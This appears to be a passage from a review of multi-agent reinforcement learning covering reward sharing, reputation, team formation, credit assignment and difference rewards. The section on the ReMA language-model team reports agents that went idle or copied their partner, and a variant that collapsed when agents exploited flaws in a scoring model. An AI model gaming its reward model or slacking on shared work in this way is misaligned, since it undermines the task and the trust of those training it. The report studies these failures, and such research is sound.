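They therefore trained a second, hostile policy that subtracts the partner's estimated value. The agent starts by cooperating and adds up how far its partner's moves fall short of what it would expect from a cooperator. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then returns to cooperation. With this rule, the pair's total reward in the prisoner's dilemma rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two selfish learners. The result was the same whether the agent had learned both policies beforehand or was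 still learning them.

The method has so far been tested only with two players, where an agent always knows whom to punish. It also assumes that both players can take the same actions and have similar incentives, although their exact payoffs may differ.

Punishment helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup. Two selfish learners had an average total of 14. The total was 16 when a selfish learner was paired with an agent that switched between policies, and 18 when it was paired with one that always used the cooperative policy. These differences are uncertain because there were only five runs, with standard deviations of up to 5. The switching agent got its partner to clean more, but also tried to zap it far more often. Morri and colleagues suggest that when the main difficulty is dividing up the work, helping a partner may achieve more than punishing it.

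## How reputations and teams emerged

In a two-agent game, an agent can respond only to how its partner has treated it. With a third agent, it can also decide how to treat a stranger based on how that stranger treated someone else, which is called indirect reciprocity. Two agents can also form a team and leave the third out. Baker tested agents trained with RUSP for both behaviors, again using the original games without shared rewards.

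### A prisoner's dilemma with an onlooker

In the first experiment, two of three agents, drawn at random each round, played the prisoner's dilemma while the third watched. The payoffs were the same as in the two-agent game, but a game lasted 20 rounds on average instead of ten. Each agent had a visible name tag, a list of 16 random numbers that changed every episode. The agents had no built-in record of reputations, so they had to use their own networks' memory to track who had defected.

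Any two agents meet in a third of the rounds, about seven times per game, so direct reciprocity alone could sustain cooperation here. Baker therefore used two special tests.

In *Hold Out*, a fixed policy that always cooperates or always defects replaces one of the agents. The agent under test sits out until the last round, when it plays the fixed policy for the first time. It can respond appropriately only by using what it saw the fixed policy do to the third agent. RUSP agents usually did so, defecting much more often against the defector than against the cooperator. Selfish agents never learned this distinction, and neither did agents trained with random weights but no uncertainty.

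An agent could pass this test without tracking individuals. If the third agent retaliates against the constant defector, the onlooker sees both of them defecting, so the simple rule "defect when there has been a lot of defection" would be enough. *Prior Rapport* is more demanding because the agent must treat two others differently in the same game:

1. Agent 1, the one under test, plays a few rounds with agent 2, another RUSP agent.
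2. Agent 2 plays against a constant defector while agent 1 watches.
3. Agent 1 plays against both of them.

Ideally, agent 1 would cooperate with agent 2 and defect against the defector. RUSP agents did cooperate more with agent 2 than with the defector, but far from perfectly. The difference reached 60% in some runs.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Baker's paper doubted that this test separates indirect from direct reciprocity. The reviewer thought the "past sample rate" affected whom the agent plays at the end of the test, but the published version explains that it applies only in training. The broader doubt remains because agent 1 has already played with agent 2, so cooperating with it again can be direct reciprocity. An agent that cooperates with proven partners and defects against all strangers would get a perfect score without learning anything from the second stage. *Hold Out* is therefore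 better evidence that agents use what they saw happen to others, although it doesn't show that they remember who did what.

### Why agents need to keep meeting defectors

In *Prior Rapport*, only agents that trained with uncertainty and often met old policies learned to tell the two partners apart. When each agent has the usual 10% chance of using an old policy, at least one of three agents does so in 27% of episodes. At 50%, a rate the reviewer mentions, this rises to 88%. Baker suggests that more varied opponents could further improve reputation tracking.

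Training can also include antisocial preferences, which are negative reward weights that make an agent gain when another loses. In a remark added after the first version of the paper, Baker reports that agents learned to track reputations much more stably when trained with these preferences. He gives no data and only suggests the idea for later work.

Negative weights might help because they can keep some agents defecting. When two agents cooperate, each earns 2, and when both defect, each earns 0. RUSP normally uses non-negative weights, so every agent prefers mutual cooperation. Once all agents reciprocate, few defectors remain for an onlooker to remember. But an agent that puts a weight of 0.4 on its own reward and −0.6 on its partner's values mutual cooperation at 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, less than the 0 from mutual defection. Even a tit-for-tat partner can't get such an agent to cooperate,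 so the others keep meeting defectors and still have a reason to identify them.

### When a good reputation is worth its cost

Geng and colleagues calculated when learners can sustain indirect reciprocity. In their model, every agent has a good or bad reputation, which a partner sees with probability q. A partner that can't see it assumes that it is good. Under the simplest rule, image scoring, cooperating gives an agent a good reputation and defecting gives it a bad one. The agents always defect against partners they see as bad and learn how to treat the rest. Cooperating with good partners is stable if

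γq > c/b,

where γ is the weight on the next round, c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the partner. An agent that defects saves c now but risks losing b in its next game, if its partner sees the bad reputation.

In Baker's game, c is 2 and b is 4, so γq must exceed 1/2. After any round, a player has about a 93% chance of playing again before the game ends. If we use this figure for γ, cooperation is stable as long as partners know about a defection at least 54% of the time. All moves are public, so selfish agents could in principle have sustained cooperation through reputations, but they did not learn to. Geng and colleagues' Q-learning agents did switch from constant defection, but they were given reputations and did not have to build them from memory.

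Image scoring also has a known weakness that matters in *Prior Rapport*. If agent 2 retaliates against the constant defector in the second stage by defecting, an onlooker that only counts defections would think less of agent 2. Under better rules, the onlooker also considers whom an agent defected against. Eight such rules, known as the leading eight, sustain cooperation in evolutionary models. Geng and colleagues found that learners can sustain all eight if γ > c/b and reputations are almost always visible. Baker did not examine which kind of rule his agents had learned, so some of their mistakes in *Prior Rapport* could have come from judging agent 2 too harshly.

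### The reciprocity gradient

An agent that learns by trial and error may struggle to learn that a good reputation is valuable, because the reward for a generous act arrives late and from someone else. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by calculating the act's delayed effect instead of waiting for it to appear in the rewards.

The agents meet in pairs. A donor chooses how much to give, from 0 to 1, and the recipient then rates the donor on the same scale. Later partners see the ratings. The learning agent observes how the others give and rate, and trains a neural network to imitate each of them. It can then use these models to calculate the reciprocity gradient, the total effect of a small change in its own behavior on its own reward. The effect passes from its gift to the recipient's rating, from the rating to the next donor's gift, and from that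 gift to the agent's reward.

Suppose giving one unit lowers the donor's reward by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2. An agent gives 0.1 more, which lowers its reward by 0.1 and raises its rating by 0.08. If two later donors each respond by giving it 0.04 more, its reward rises by 2 × 2 × 0.04 = 0.16. The agent therefore gains 0.06 overall, although the original recipient gave nothing back. The full calculation also includes longer chains, in which the agent's behavior changes the reputations of others.

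In the main test, the learner faced one agent that always defected and one partner that gave more when both its own reputation and the learner's were good. To do well, the learner had to adjust its gifts and ratings to the circumstances. It reached 99% of the reference reward for full cooperation. Standard methods that learn only from sampled rewards settled on giving almost nothing, whatever the partner's reputation.

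Lin and colleagues also ran the control missing from *Prior Rapport*, in which each agent met every other only once in each role. This removed most opportunities for direct reciprocity. The learner's reward fell from 99% to 79% of the reference. The learner still adjusted its gifts to its partners' reputations, but it now gave everyone the same rating. Direct reciprocity probably accounts for part of the original result, although the control episodes were also shorter, so agents had less time to benefit from a good reputation.

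This method and RUSP solve different problems. Lin and colleagues train one agent to do well in a population whose rules stay fixed, and in some tests those rules come from the leading eight. The agent needs no shared rewards, even in training, but it must be able to model the others. RUSP agents all learn at the same time, with no existing reputation system to join.

### Learning the reputation rules too

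*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Baker's question because its agents also have to develop the reputation rules. Each of ten agents keeps a private score for every other agent, updates it from gossip and its own encounters, and uses it to decide whether to help. The agents learn from their game rewards how to update and use the scores, but an added training term also pulls each agent's scores toward the average of its neighbors' scores.

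These agents learned to cooperate with each other in a donation game, while agents trained with ordinary proximal policy optimization ended up defecting. Cooperation fell without gossip, and never developed when the agents could not update scores from their own encounters.

The agents learned odd rules, however. In a fully connected network, they tended to defect against partners they had previously cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had defected against. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, agents with few connections cooperated only some of the time if both sides had cooperated in the last encounter, and always cooperated otherwise. Such an agent would keep helping a partner that always defected, so its high rate of cooperation is not evidence of reciprocity.

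### Why selfish learners fail to form alliances

Choosing a teammate can itself be a social dilemma. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games with a fixed total reward. In 54% of them, one player could put the other two in a social dilemma by sticking to a fixed strategy.

In one example, called Matching, three players each pick 0 or 1. A player whose pick differs from both others gets nothing, and the other two get 1/2 each. If all three picks are the same, each gets 1/3. If one player always picks 0, the other two do best by both picking 1. But a player who picks 1 alone gets nothing, and picking 0 is never worse for either of them. Policy gradient learners ended up both picking 0 unless they started with both picking 1.

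Hughes and colleagues helped their agents form alliances by letting them agree on contracts about future actions. Baker wanted teams to form without contracts, because a long sequence of cooperative actions can be hard to specify in advance.

### Prisoner's Buddy

Baker's first test of team formation, *Prisoner's Buddy*, reduces the problem to choosing a partner. In each round, an agent chooses one other agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other each get a reward of 2. If an agent chooses another that doesn't choose it back, the chooser loses 2 and the chosen agent gets 1. An agent that sits out gets 0 if nobody chooses it.

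This is a stag hunt when there are two players, but with more players an agent can also be tempted to change partners. Suppose Alice and Bob are a team, and Eve wants to replace Bob.

| Choices | Alice | Bob | Eve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob choose each other, Eve sits out | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Eve chooses Alice, who stays with Bob | 3 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| Alice and Eve choose each other, Bob still chooses Alice | 3 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
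| Alice and Eve choose each other, Bob sits out | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If Alice and Eve both switch to choosing each other, Alice's reward rises from 2 to 3. She gets 2 from the new team and 1 from Bob until he stops choosing her. Baker compares this temptation to a prisoner's dilemma, but Alice can't gain by acting alone. If she chooses Eve while Eve sits out, her reward falls to −1, and if Eve has already chosen her, she gets 3 whether she switches or stays. The original team is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but two players can gain by coordinating to break it up.

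Agents first have to find partners. Compared with sitting out, Alice gains 1 if the agent she chooses has also chosen her, and loses 2 otherwise. Choosing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a returned choice is above 2/3. With five agents choosing at random, that chance is at most 1/4, so a selfish learner does better to sit out. If half of Alice's training reward comes from her intended partner, the threshold in the stag hunt formula falls from 2/3 to 1/6, and trying to form a team becomes worthwhile.

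In the five-player experiment, selfish agents formed no teams and earned nothing. RUSP agents formed pairs that often lasted nearly the whole episode, and they did this more reliably when they had trained with more uncertainty. The environment also helped them coordinate by giving them four steps between scoring rounds in which they could signal their choices without penalty.

#### Training with and without groups

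Baker also compared RUSP, which draws its groups from integer partitions, with a variant in which every agent put some weight on every other agent's reward in all episodes. Agents trained with partitions formed more stable teams. Baker suggests that experience with separate groups teaches agents to form such groups when none are assigned.

With five agents, three of the seven partitions contain at least one pair, and one of them, 2+2+1 (two pairs and one agent alone), is the arrangement that earns the most in this game. A given agent is in a pair in 23% of episodes. With a fully random matrix, no such groups exist, and an agent's weight on each of the others averages 1/5.

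Another possible explanation is that the agents trained without partitions did worse because the test was less familiar to them. With partitions, one in seven training episodes is selfish and so has the same reward weights as the test, whereas a fully random matrix almost never produces those weights. Baker acknowledges that he could not directly verify his own explanation.

### Oasis: three agents and food for two

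In *Oasis*, a simulated physical world, agents have to work out for themselves how to act as a team. Three agents move around an area with one food source. Each starts with 20 health, the maximum, and loses 1 per step. The food provides 2.1 to 2.7 health per step, enough for two agents but not for three. An agent can attack another, which reduces the victim's health by 5. Agents earn 1 point for each step they stay alive and lose 100 when they die. A dead agent waits at the edge of the area for 100 steps before it can return.

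Two agents can secure the food by driving away the third, but their alliance may not last. Suppose Alice and Bob defeat Eve, but Bob is badly hurt. When Eve returns at full health, Alice could side with her against Bob.

#### Who dies

If two agents work together against the third, most deaths in an episode should fall on the same agent. Baker measured this in two ways: the largest share of deaths suffered by any one agent, and the entropy of the death distribution,

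H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is agent i's share of the deaths. With natural logarithms, H is about 1.10 when deaths are spread evenly over three agents and 0 when one agent suffers them all. If one agent suffers 90% and the others 5% each, it is about 0.39.

Deaths were spread fairly evenly among selfish agents. They were spread less evenly among RUSP agents, especially those trained with uncertainty. When agents were trained with σ_max = 1, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had kept it away from the food.

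Both measures can exaggerate teamwork when there are few deaths. If three deaths fall on agents at random, the agent that dies most often accounts for 63% of them on average, and with a single death the figure is always 100%. Baker also reports that RUSP agents died less often than selfish ones, which could explain some of the difference between the two groups on these measures. A comparison with random deaths would show how much.

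#### Which results the reviewers saw

The NeurIPS reviews of Baker's paper concern the submitted version, which had weaker *Oasis* results than the published one. The meta-reviewer wrote that mean reward and total deaths seemed the same in all conditions. A reviewer asked in what sense the agents had solved the dilemma if their rewards were similar, and suggested entropy as a more forgiving measure of team formation.

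The published version includes the entropy measure and reports that RUSP agents earned more and died less often than selfish agents, so the criticism that nothing had improved does not apply to it. The meta-reviewer was also concerned that asking for better *Oasis* results might encourage an author to adjust the experiment until it gave the desired outcome.

Another reviewer of Baker's paper noted that the submitted version gave no real argument that *Oasis* is a social dilemma. The published version cites the poor results of selfish agents, but this is only partial evidence, because agents can also do badly when a game is hard to learn. Comparing what cooperators and defectors earn, as Hughes and colleagues had done for Cleanup and Harvest, would be more convincing.

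Baker also trained agents in fixed teams of two and one. The two teammates consistently controlled the food and earned more than RUSP agents. Better teamwork was therefore possible in *Oasis*, and Baker concludes that the RUSP agents failed to learn it even after millions of episodes. Lack of exposure to such teams is an unlikely reason, because with three agents, RUSP groups two against one in a third of its training episodes.

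#### A team at the third agent's expense

A stable team in *Oasis* keeps the third agent from eating. The group's resulting loss can be estimated from the rules, assuming the food provides 2.4 health per step, the middle of its range, and ignoring fighting and the time agents need to reach the food.

If two agents keep the third away, the third survives for about 20 steps, dies, waits 100 steps, and returns to starve again. If all three share equally, each loses only 0.2 health per step and can last 100 steps. One then dies, and the other two recover fully while it is away. The agents can take turns being the one that dies.

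| | Two exclude the third | All three share |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 steps | About 8 | 5 |
| Reward per step for each teammate | 1 | 0.67 |
| Reward per step for the third agent | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| Total reward per step | 1.33 | 2 |

The team wastes food, because the food provides 2.4 health and two agents need only 2. Each teammate still does better than it would by sharing with the third agent, but the third agent loses more than the two teammates gain together. Attacks would kill the excluded agent even sooner and further lower the total for all three.

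These figures describe idealized play, and Baker did not test this sharing arrangement. They fit his finding that RUSP agents earned more on average than selfish agents, since both groups may have fallen well short of the best total. But they mean a more stable team is not necessarily better for the group. In *Prisoner's Buddy*, each new pair adds 4 points to the total and takes nothing from the agent left over. In *Oasis*, the death measures give their best score when one agent suffers every death.

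## Why shared rewards slow learning

An agent that trains on its own game reward can judge an action by the reward it brings. When part of its training reward comes from other agents' rewards, that reward also changes with events the agent didn't influence. The agent then needs more experience for credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent's action contributed to a shared reward.

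### One agent's signal and everyone else's noise

A simple model shows how this slowdown depends on the retained share s. The model is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose an agent in a group of n can take an action that raises its own game reward by d and doesn't change anyone else's. The other agents' game rewards vary independently from episode to episode, each with variance σ². The agent keeps a share s of its own reward and receives (1 − s)/(n − 1) of each other agent's.

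The action then raises the agent's training reward by sd. The variances of independent rewards add up, and each weight enters the variance squared, so the noise from the others has a variance of

(n − 1) × ((1 − s)/(n − 1))² × σ² = (1 − s)²σ²/(n − 1).

Dividing this by the squared signal gives

(1 − s)²/((n − 1)s²) × σ²/d².

Only the first factor, the noise ratio, depends on reward sharing. It is 0 for a selfish agent and n − 1 for a full team reward, where s = 1/n. Averaging over many episodes divides the noise variance by their number, so an agent with twice the noise ratio needs twice as many episodes to average out the others' noise equally well.

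With seven agents, the noise ratio is 6 under the team reward and about 1 at s = 0.29, the share that did best in Commons Harvest. Suppose an action yields one extra apple and each other agent's harvest has a standard deviation of three apples. Under the team reward, the extra apple adds 0.14 to the training reward, while the others' harvests add noise with a standard deviation of 1.05. Averaging that noise down to 0.14 takes 54 episodes. At s = 0.29, the extra apple adds 0.29 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87, so nine episodes are enough.

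### What the calculation leaves out

The most important thing the model leaves out is how an agent's actions affect others, which reward sharing is meant to capture. Suppose instead that the action lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises the six others' combined reward by 3. The next table compares the noise ratios for both kinds of action, with σ and d set to 1.

| Own reward to each other agent's | Retained share s | Action that affects only the agent | Action that costs 1 and gives others 3 |
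|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 (team reward) | 0.14 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 5 : 2 | 0.29 | 1 | 24 |
| 3 : 1 | 0.33 | 0.7 | no signal |
| 5 : 1 | 0.45 | 0.2 | signal favors defecting |

Keeping more of its own reward helps an agent learn skills such as reaching an apple quickly, but makes it harder to learn that cleaning the river is worthwhile. At the self-interest level s*, which is 1/3 in this example, the agent is indifferent and gets no signal in favor of cooperating. Noise can therefore explain why Willis and colleagues' groups earned more at s* than under a team reward only if much of what those agents still had to learn concerned their own rewards.

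The model also leaves out luck in the agent's own reward. If that reward varies as much as each of the other agents' rewards, the total noise ratio is 1 for a selfish agent, about 2 at s = 0.29 and 7 for the team reward. The team reward then needs about three and a half times as many episodes as s = 0.29, rather than six times as many.

The other agents' rewards are usually not independent. If any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, the noise ratio for a team of seven is 21, instead of the 6 it would be with independent rewards. A value function can reduce the noise by predicting part of the others' rewards from the current state, but its predictions become outdated as the others learn.

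### How the cost grows with the number of agents

Research on policy gradients finds the same linear growth. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, consider agents that all train on one shared reward. They split the variance of an agent's estimated gradient approximately into two parts:

variance ≈ σ²(self) + (n − 1) × σ²(others)

Some of the noise in an agent's gradient estimate comes from its own random exploration, and the rest comes from everyone else's. As the number of agents grows, each update needs more samples to keep the estimate equally accurate. Yang and Liu credit this result to an earlier paper, *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021). Averaging the shared reward instead of summing it shrinks both the signal and the noise but leaves their ratio the same.

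Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *TAR²* that the variance grows roughly linearly with the number of agents. They split the shared advantage, which measures how much better a joint action was than expected, into an agent's own contribution and the contributions of the other agents. Their proof gives only an upper limit on the variance, so it supports linear growth but doesn't establish it. If the other agents' contributions were perfectly correlated, the variance would grow with the square of their number.

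#### A limit for any learning method

Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that even the best possible method needs a number of trials that grows almost linearly with the number of agents if it sees only the shared reward. So even if policy gradient learners use that reward badly, that can't be the only reason they learn slowly.

In their example, each agent has two actions, one of which always pays 1 and the other 0. The learner sees only the average over all agents. That average has n + 1 possible values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different records, and a learner can end up with at most that many different policies. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns of right actions, and each policy does well on only a tiny fraction of them. To be sure of coming within 0.05 of the best average reward, the learner therefore needs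 at least

m = (0.32n − 1.39)/ln(n + 1)

trials. If every agent could see its own reward, it would only have to try each action once, however large the group.

Bagnell and Ng illustrate the result with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial per day. They suggest that learning might take on the order of 100,000 days, but this estimate ignores the formula's constant and logarithm. With both included, the formula gives a minimum of only about 2,800 days. For seven agents, the minimum is less than one trial, so the formula sets no useful limit for groups as small as those in most reward-sharing experiments.

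They also proved that the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of n if the learner sees each agent's reward separately. This result assumes that each agent directly influences only a few neighbors and that exploration covers every local situation often enough. The learner still aims for the highest total reward, but it learns faster because it can see which agent earned what.

In one experiment, agents had to keep a ring of computers running, where one machine's failure made its neighbors more likely to fail. Agents that received only neighborhood rewards needed about the same number of examples at every ring size tested, up to more than 100 machines. With the shared reward, the number of examples needed grew roughly linearly with the size of the ring. However, learning from neighborhood rewards was not guaranteed to find the best joint solution.

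Le and Ta (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*. They ran one algorithm in two scenarios of a foraging game, and agents with a shared reward learned to cooperate in both. Separate rewards can speed up learning, especially in large groups, but can also lead agents to a worse outcome when the task requires cooperation. They also derived upper limits on the number of samples needed. If no agent can affect any other, the limit for ordinary policy gradients on the total reward is n times the limit for a version that omits rewards an agent can't affect. Because these are upper limits, the true gap may be smaller.

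#### When success requires everyone

In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) give an example in which the difficulty of learning from a shared reward grows exponentially with the number of agents. Each of n agents picks 0 or 1, at first with equal probability. They all receive a reward of 1 if everyone picks 1, and nothing otherwise. A policy gradient step based on one sample goes in the right direction with probability 0.5ⁿ, which is 1 in 4 for two agents and 1 in 128 for seven.

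The paper's formal statement rewards any unanimous choice, but its proof uses the version described here. Under the reward in the formal statement, the pull toward all zeros would exactly cancel the pull toward all ones at the start, so the agents would have no right direction to learn in.

Unless every agent picks 1, the reward is 0 and the policies don't change. A low chance of a correct step therefore means that the agents usually learn nothing, not that most steps are wrong. Lowe and colleagues point out that the variance of the gradient falls as the group grows. But the squared signal falls faster, and the noise variance divided by the squared signal is 2ⁿ − 1 for n agents.

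| Agents | Noise ratio with independent rewards | Minimum trials in Bagnell and Ng's example | Noise ratio when all must pick 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | less than 1 | 127 |
| 20 | 19 | 2 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 99 | 7 | about 10³⁰ |

These rates differ because the three examples make learning hard in different ways. With independent rewards, an agent's action always has the same effect, but each additional agent adds some noise. Bagnell and Ng's example has no random noise, but learning is limited by how little information one average gives about n unknown actions. A clever learner there could plan joint tests instead of treating the others' actions as noise. In Lowe and colleagues' example, an agent's choice matters only when all the others pick 1, so the signal almost disappears.

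In that last example, all the agents have the same game reward, so every reward weight matrix whose rows sum to one gives them the same training reward. Reward sharing therefore doesn't cause the difficulty, which resembles that of the weak-link game.

Baker writes, without citing a source, that the credit assignment problem grows exponentially with the number of agents in cooperative settings. The claim is true of games where the agents succeed only if all of them do their part at the same time, but it is too pessimistic for games where the shared reward is the sum of the agents' individual rewards.

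Credit assignment can be hard even with two agents. In another experiment by Lowe and colleagues, a speaker saw the color of a target landmark and had to tell a listener where to go. If the speaker sent the right message but the listener went the wrong way, both received a low reward, which discouraged the speaker from sending the right message again. After 25,000 episodes, listeners trained with five standard methods reached the target between 14% and 32% of the time. Listeners trained with a value function that also took the other agent's observations and actions as input reached it 84% of the time.

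### Why agents become lazy

Noise in the shared reward hides the effect of an agent's action, but the noise will average out over enough episodes. A lazy agent has learned to do little because its teammates' work already earns it the shared reward, and more training may only strengthen this habit.

With a team reward, an agent whose work raises the group's total also raises its own training reward, so it gains nothing by being lazy. But the agent may never discover that its work has this effect, particularly if a teammate learns faster.

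For example, suppose an agent and its teammate share a reward of 1 for completing a task. While the teammate is unskilled, the pair succeeds 40% of the time if the agent does nothing and 80% if it helps. Once the teammate has improved, the rates are 90% and 95%. Helping is still better, but the benefit is harder to detect because the variance of the reward is now about 28 times the squared difference between the two success rates, up from about 1.3 times. The agent also has little reason to try anything else when doing nothing usually leads to a reward. Its clumsy first attempts to help might even get in the teammate's way and lower the shared reward.

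A team in Commons Harvest can earn more when most of its members stand idle, so inactivity is not always a failure of learning. To show that an agent is harmfully lazy, an experiment has to show that the team would earn more if the agent did more.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2025) cites earlier work on lazy agents, including a 2018 paper by Sunehag and colleagues on value decomposition, which splits a team's expected reward into a part for each agent. According to Zhang and colleagues, most of this earlier work concerned agents that act at the same time and seldom receive a reward. Their own study found laziness in language models that take turns.

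### A lazy partner in a language-model team

Zhang and colleagues examined ReMA, a framework in which two agents solve math problems. A meta-thinking agent plans the next step, a reasoning agent carries it out, and they alternate until they have an answer. Both agents are the same language model with different instructions. Only the final answer earns a reward, and training gives every turn in a solution the same credit.

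The trained reasoning agent was often lazy, replying with a blank or repeating what its partner had written, even though the agents took turns and a useless reply left the partner with less to work with. In one example, the pair had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The meta-thinking agent counted only one E and calculated 2,520. The reasoning agent returned a blank and then gave 2,520 as the final answer. In a team where both agents contributed, the reasoning agent accounted for both repeated letters and got the correct answer, 1,260.

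#### Measuring inactivity

To measure how much each turn mattered, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to that turn's text and recorded how much its predictions for the next turn changed. A small change meant the turn had little influence. This method measures influence, not usefulness, since a misleading reply can also change what comes next.

Before training, both agents had considerable influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent came to dominate. The team's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4% after training. Telling the reasoning agent never to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%, but that agent's influence stayed below its level before training.

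#### The proposed cause

Zhang and colleagues attribute the laziness mainly to a detail of the training formula rather than to the shared reward itself. The formula averages over the turns in each solution, so each turn has a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn solution and 1/4 in a four-turn one. If both solutions are correct, training reinforces the opening of the shorter one about twice as strongly. In the first 20 training steps, solutions with blank or copied replies were consistently shorter than other solutions, so they would benefit from this bias.

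The argument that the formula favors short solutions holds for successes but not for failures. Zhang and colleagues write that short failures receive a smaller penalty, but the same weights make the penalty on each turn larger. If short and long solutions succeed equally often, the effects on successes and failures cancel on average, so the formula doesn't guarantee a bias toward short solutions.

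Their experiments support the explanation better. They built a corrected system that removes the averaging, rewards influential turns and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. When they restored only the averaging, the score on the OlympiadBench problems fell from 52.3% to 47.9%. Removing the averaging reduced laziness but did not eliminate it. Equal credit for every turn probably contributes too, because it reinforces a blank reply in a correct solution as much as a useful one.

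#### Results

The next table compares average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. The single agent learned from the same kind of reward without a partner.

| Model size (parameters) | Single agent | ReMA team | Corrected team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

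At every model size, the ReMA team did worse than a single agent, and the corrected team did better than both. The averages give some very small tests the same weight as larger ones. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement from 16.7% as a single agent to 20% in the corrected team is one more correct answer. The consistent pattern across model sizes is stronger evidence than any one of these differences.

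Training was also unstable. The 7-billion-parameter ReMA team's reward dropped to zero after 150 training steps, while the corrected team kept improving. A version in which another model scored every turn separately collapsed after only 30 steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute this collapse to the agents exploiting flaws in the scoring model, which suggests that more detailed credit helps only if it is accurate.

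The two agents share one network, so neither gains by leaving the work to the other. The study shows that a role can become inactive under a shared reward, but it does not show that a separate, self-interested agent has learned to exploit its partner.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) still lists assigning credit under a shared reward as an open problem, because nearly silent agents receive the same credit as active ones. It also describes teams in which a coordinating agent gives most of the work to a single helper. When a team takes between 1,000 and 10,000 coordination steps before its only reward, the signal for each decision can become very weak. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) attributes inefficient training to giving all agents the same reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*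 (2026) notes that simple ways of estimating each agent's contribution require too much computation for long texts.

### What random weights add to the cost

In Baker's Oasis experiments with RUSP, 1,000 training iterations used about 3.8 million episodes averaging 1,000 steps each, or roughly 3.8 billion time steps. Training took about half a day on eight graphics processors and 2,000 ordinary processors.

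Baker tried the method only in small groups, with at most five agents in the main experiments, so its performance in large groups is unknown. He suggests that training could start with little reward sharing or few agents and gradually increase either.

Random weights also make the noise vary between episodes. For an action that affects only agent i's own game reward, the noise ratio is the sum of its squared weights on the others divided by its squared weight on itself. In the earlier five-agent example, agent 3 had a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.2 on each of two others, so its ratio was about 0.2. Agent 5 had 0.1 on itself and 0.9 on its partner, so its ratio was 81. An agent learns little about earning its own reward from an episode like agent 5's, but selfish episodes have no noise of this kind, and what the network learns in them can carry over to other episodes.

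The value function is also harder to learn, because in RUSP it must predict returns for every matrix the sampling procedure can produce, whereas in ordinary training it does so for only one reward function. The agents' behavior depends on what they can see of the matrix W, so their game returns change with W too. The value function therefore can't predict each agent's game return once and combine the predictions using the weights in each new matrix.

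For n agents, the value function receives the state of the game plus n² + 2n³ numbers, which make up the true matrix and all the noisy copies and uncertainties.

| Agents | Numbers describing the weights, policy | Numbers describing the weights, value function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 18 | 63 |
| 5 | 50 | 275 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,100 |

The network needs enough varied episodes to learn how the weights affect play.

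Baker did not measure how much of the training agents needed was due to random weights. Oasis is also hard to learn because it involves physical movement, long episodes, and fights whose consequences may appear many steps later. Agents in fixed teams did better there, but they had only one set of reward weights to learn and always had the same teammate, so the comparison can't separate the difficulty of learning many reward functions from the difficulty of finding a partner.

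## Keeping a shared goal while separating credit

Several training methods keep the group's total reward as the goal but remove some of the noise that a team reward adds to an agent's learning signal. They do this by changing the reward, the value function, which rewards an agent counts, or how much agents share rewards at each stage of training.

### Difference rewards

In work published in 2001, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed comparing the group's result with what would have happened if one agent had done something else. Let G(a) be the group's total reward when the agents take the joint action a. Let a₋ᵢ be the actions of everyone except agent i, and cᵢ a default action, such as standing still. Agent i's difference reward is

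Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

In the earlier Cleanup example, agent 3 either cleaned the river or ate two apples. Suppose it can also stand idle, in which case each of the others gets two fewer apples, just as when it eats.

| Agent 3's action | Game rewards | Total | Team reward | Agent 3's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6, 3, 0 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Eat | 4, 1, 2 | 7 | 2.33 | 2 |
| Stand idle | 4, 1, 0 | 5 | 1.67 | 0 |

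The difference reward subtracts the same 5 apples whatever agent 3 does. Cleaning therefore beats eating by 2 points, as it does in the total, so agent 3 still has an incentive to help the group. A different default would shift all three difference rewards by the same amount.

Now suppose agent 1 finds four extra apples that would have been there whether or not agent 3 cleaned. The total rises from 9 to 13, and the team reward for cleaning rises from 3 to 4.33, although agent 3 did nothing new. Its difference reward stays at 4, because the total without its help also rises by four. If the other agents' rewards vary independently of agent 3's action, this subtraction removes all of their noise. Some noise remains if luck changes how useful the action is. For example, cleaning adds fewer apples when agent 1 is too far from the field to pick any.

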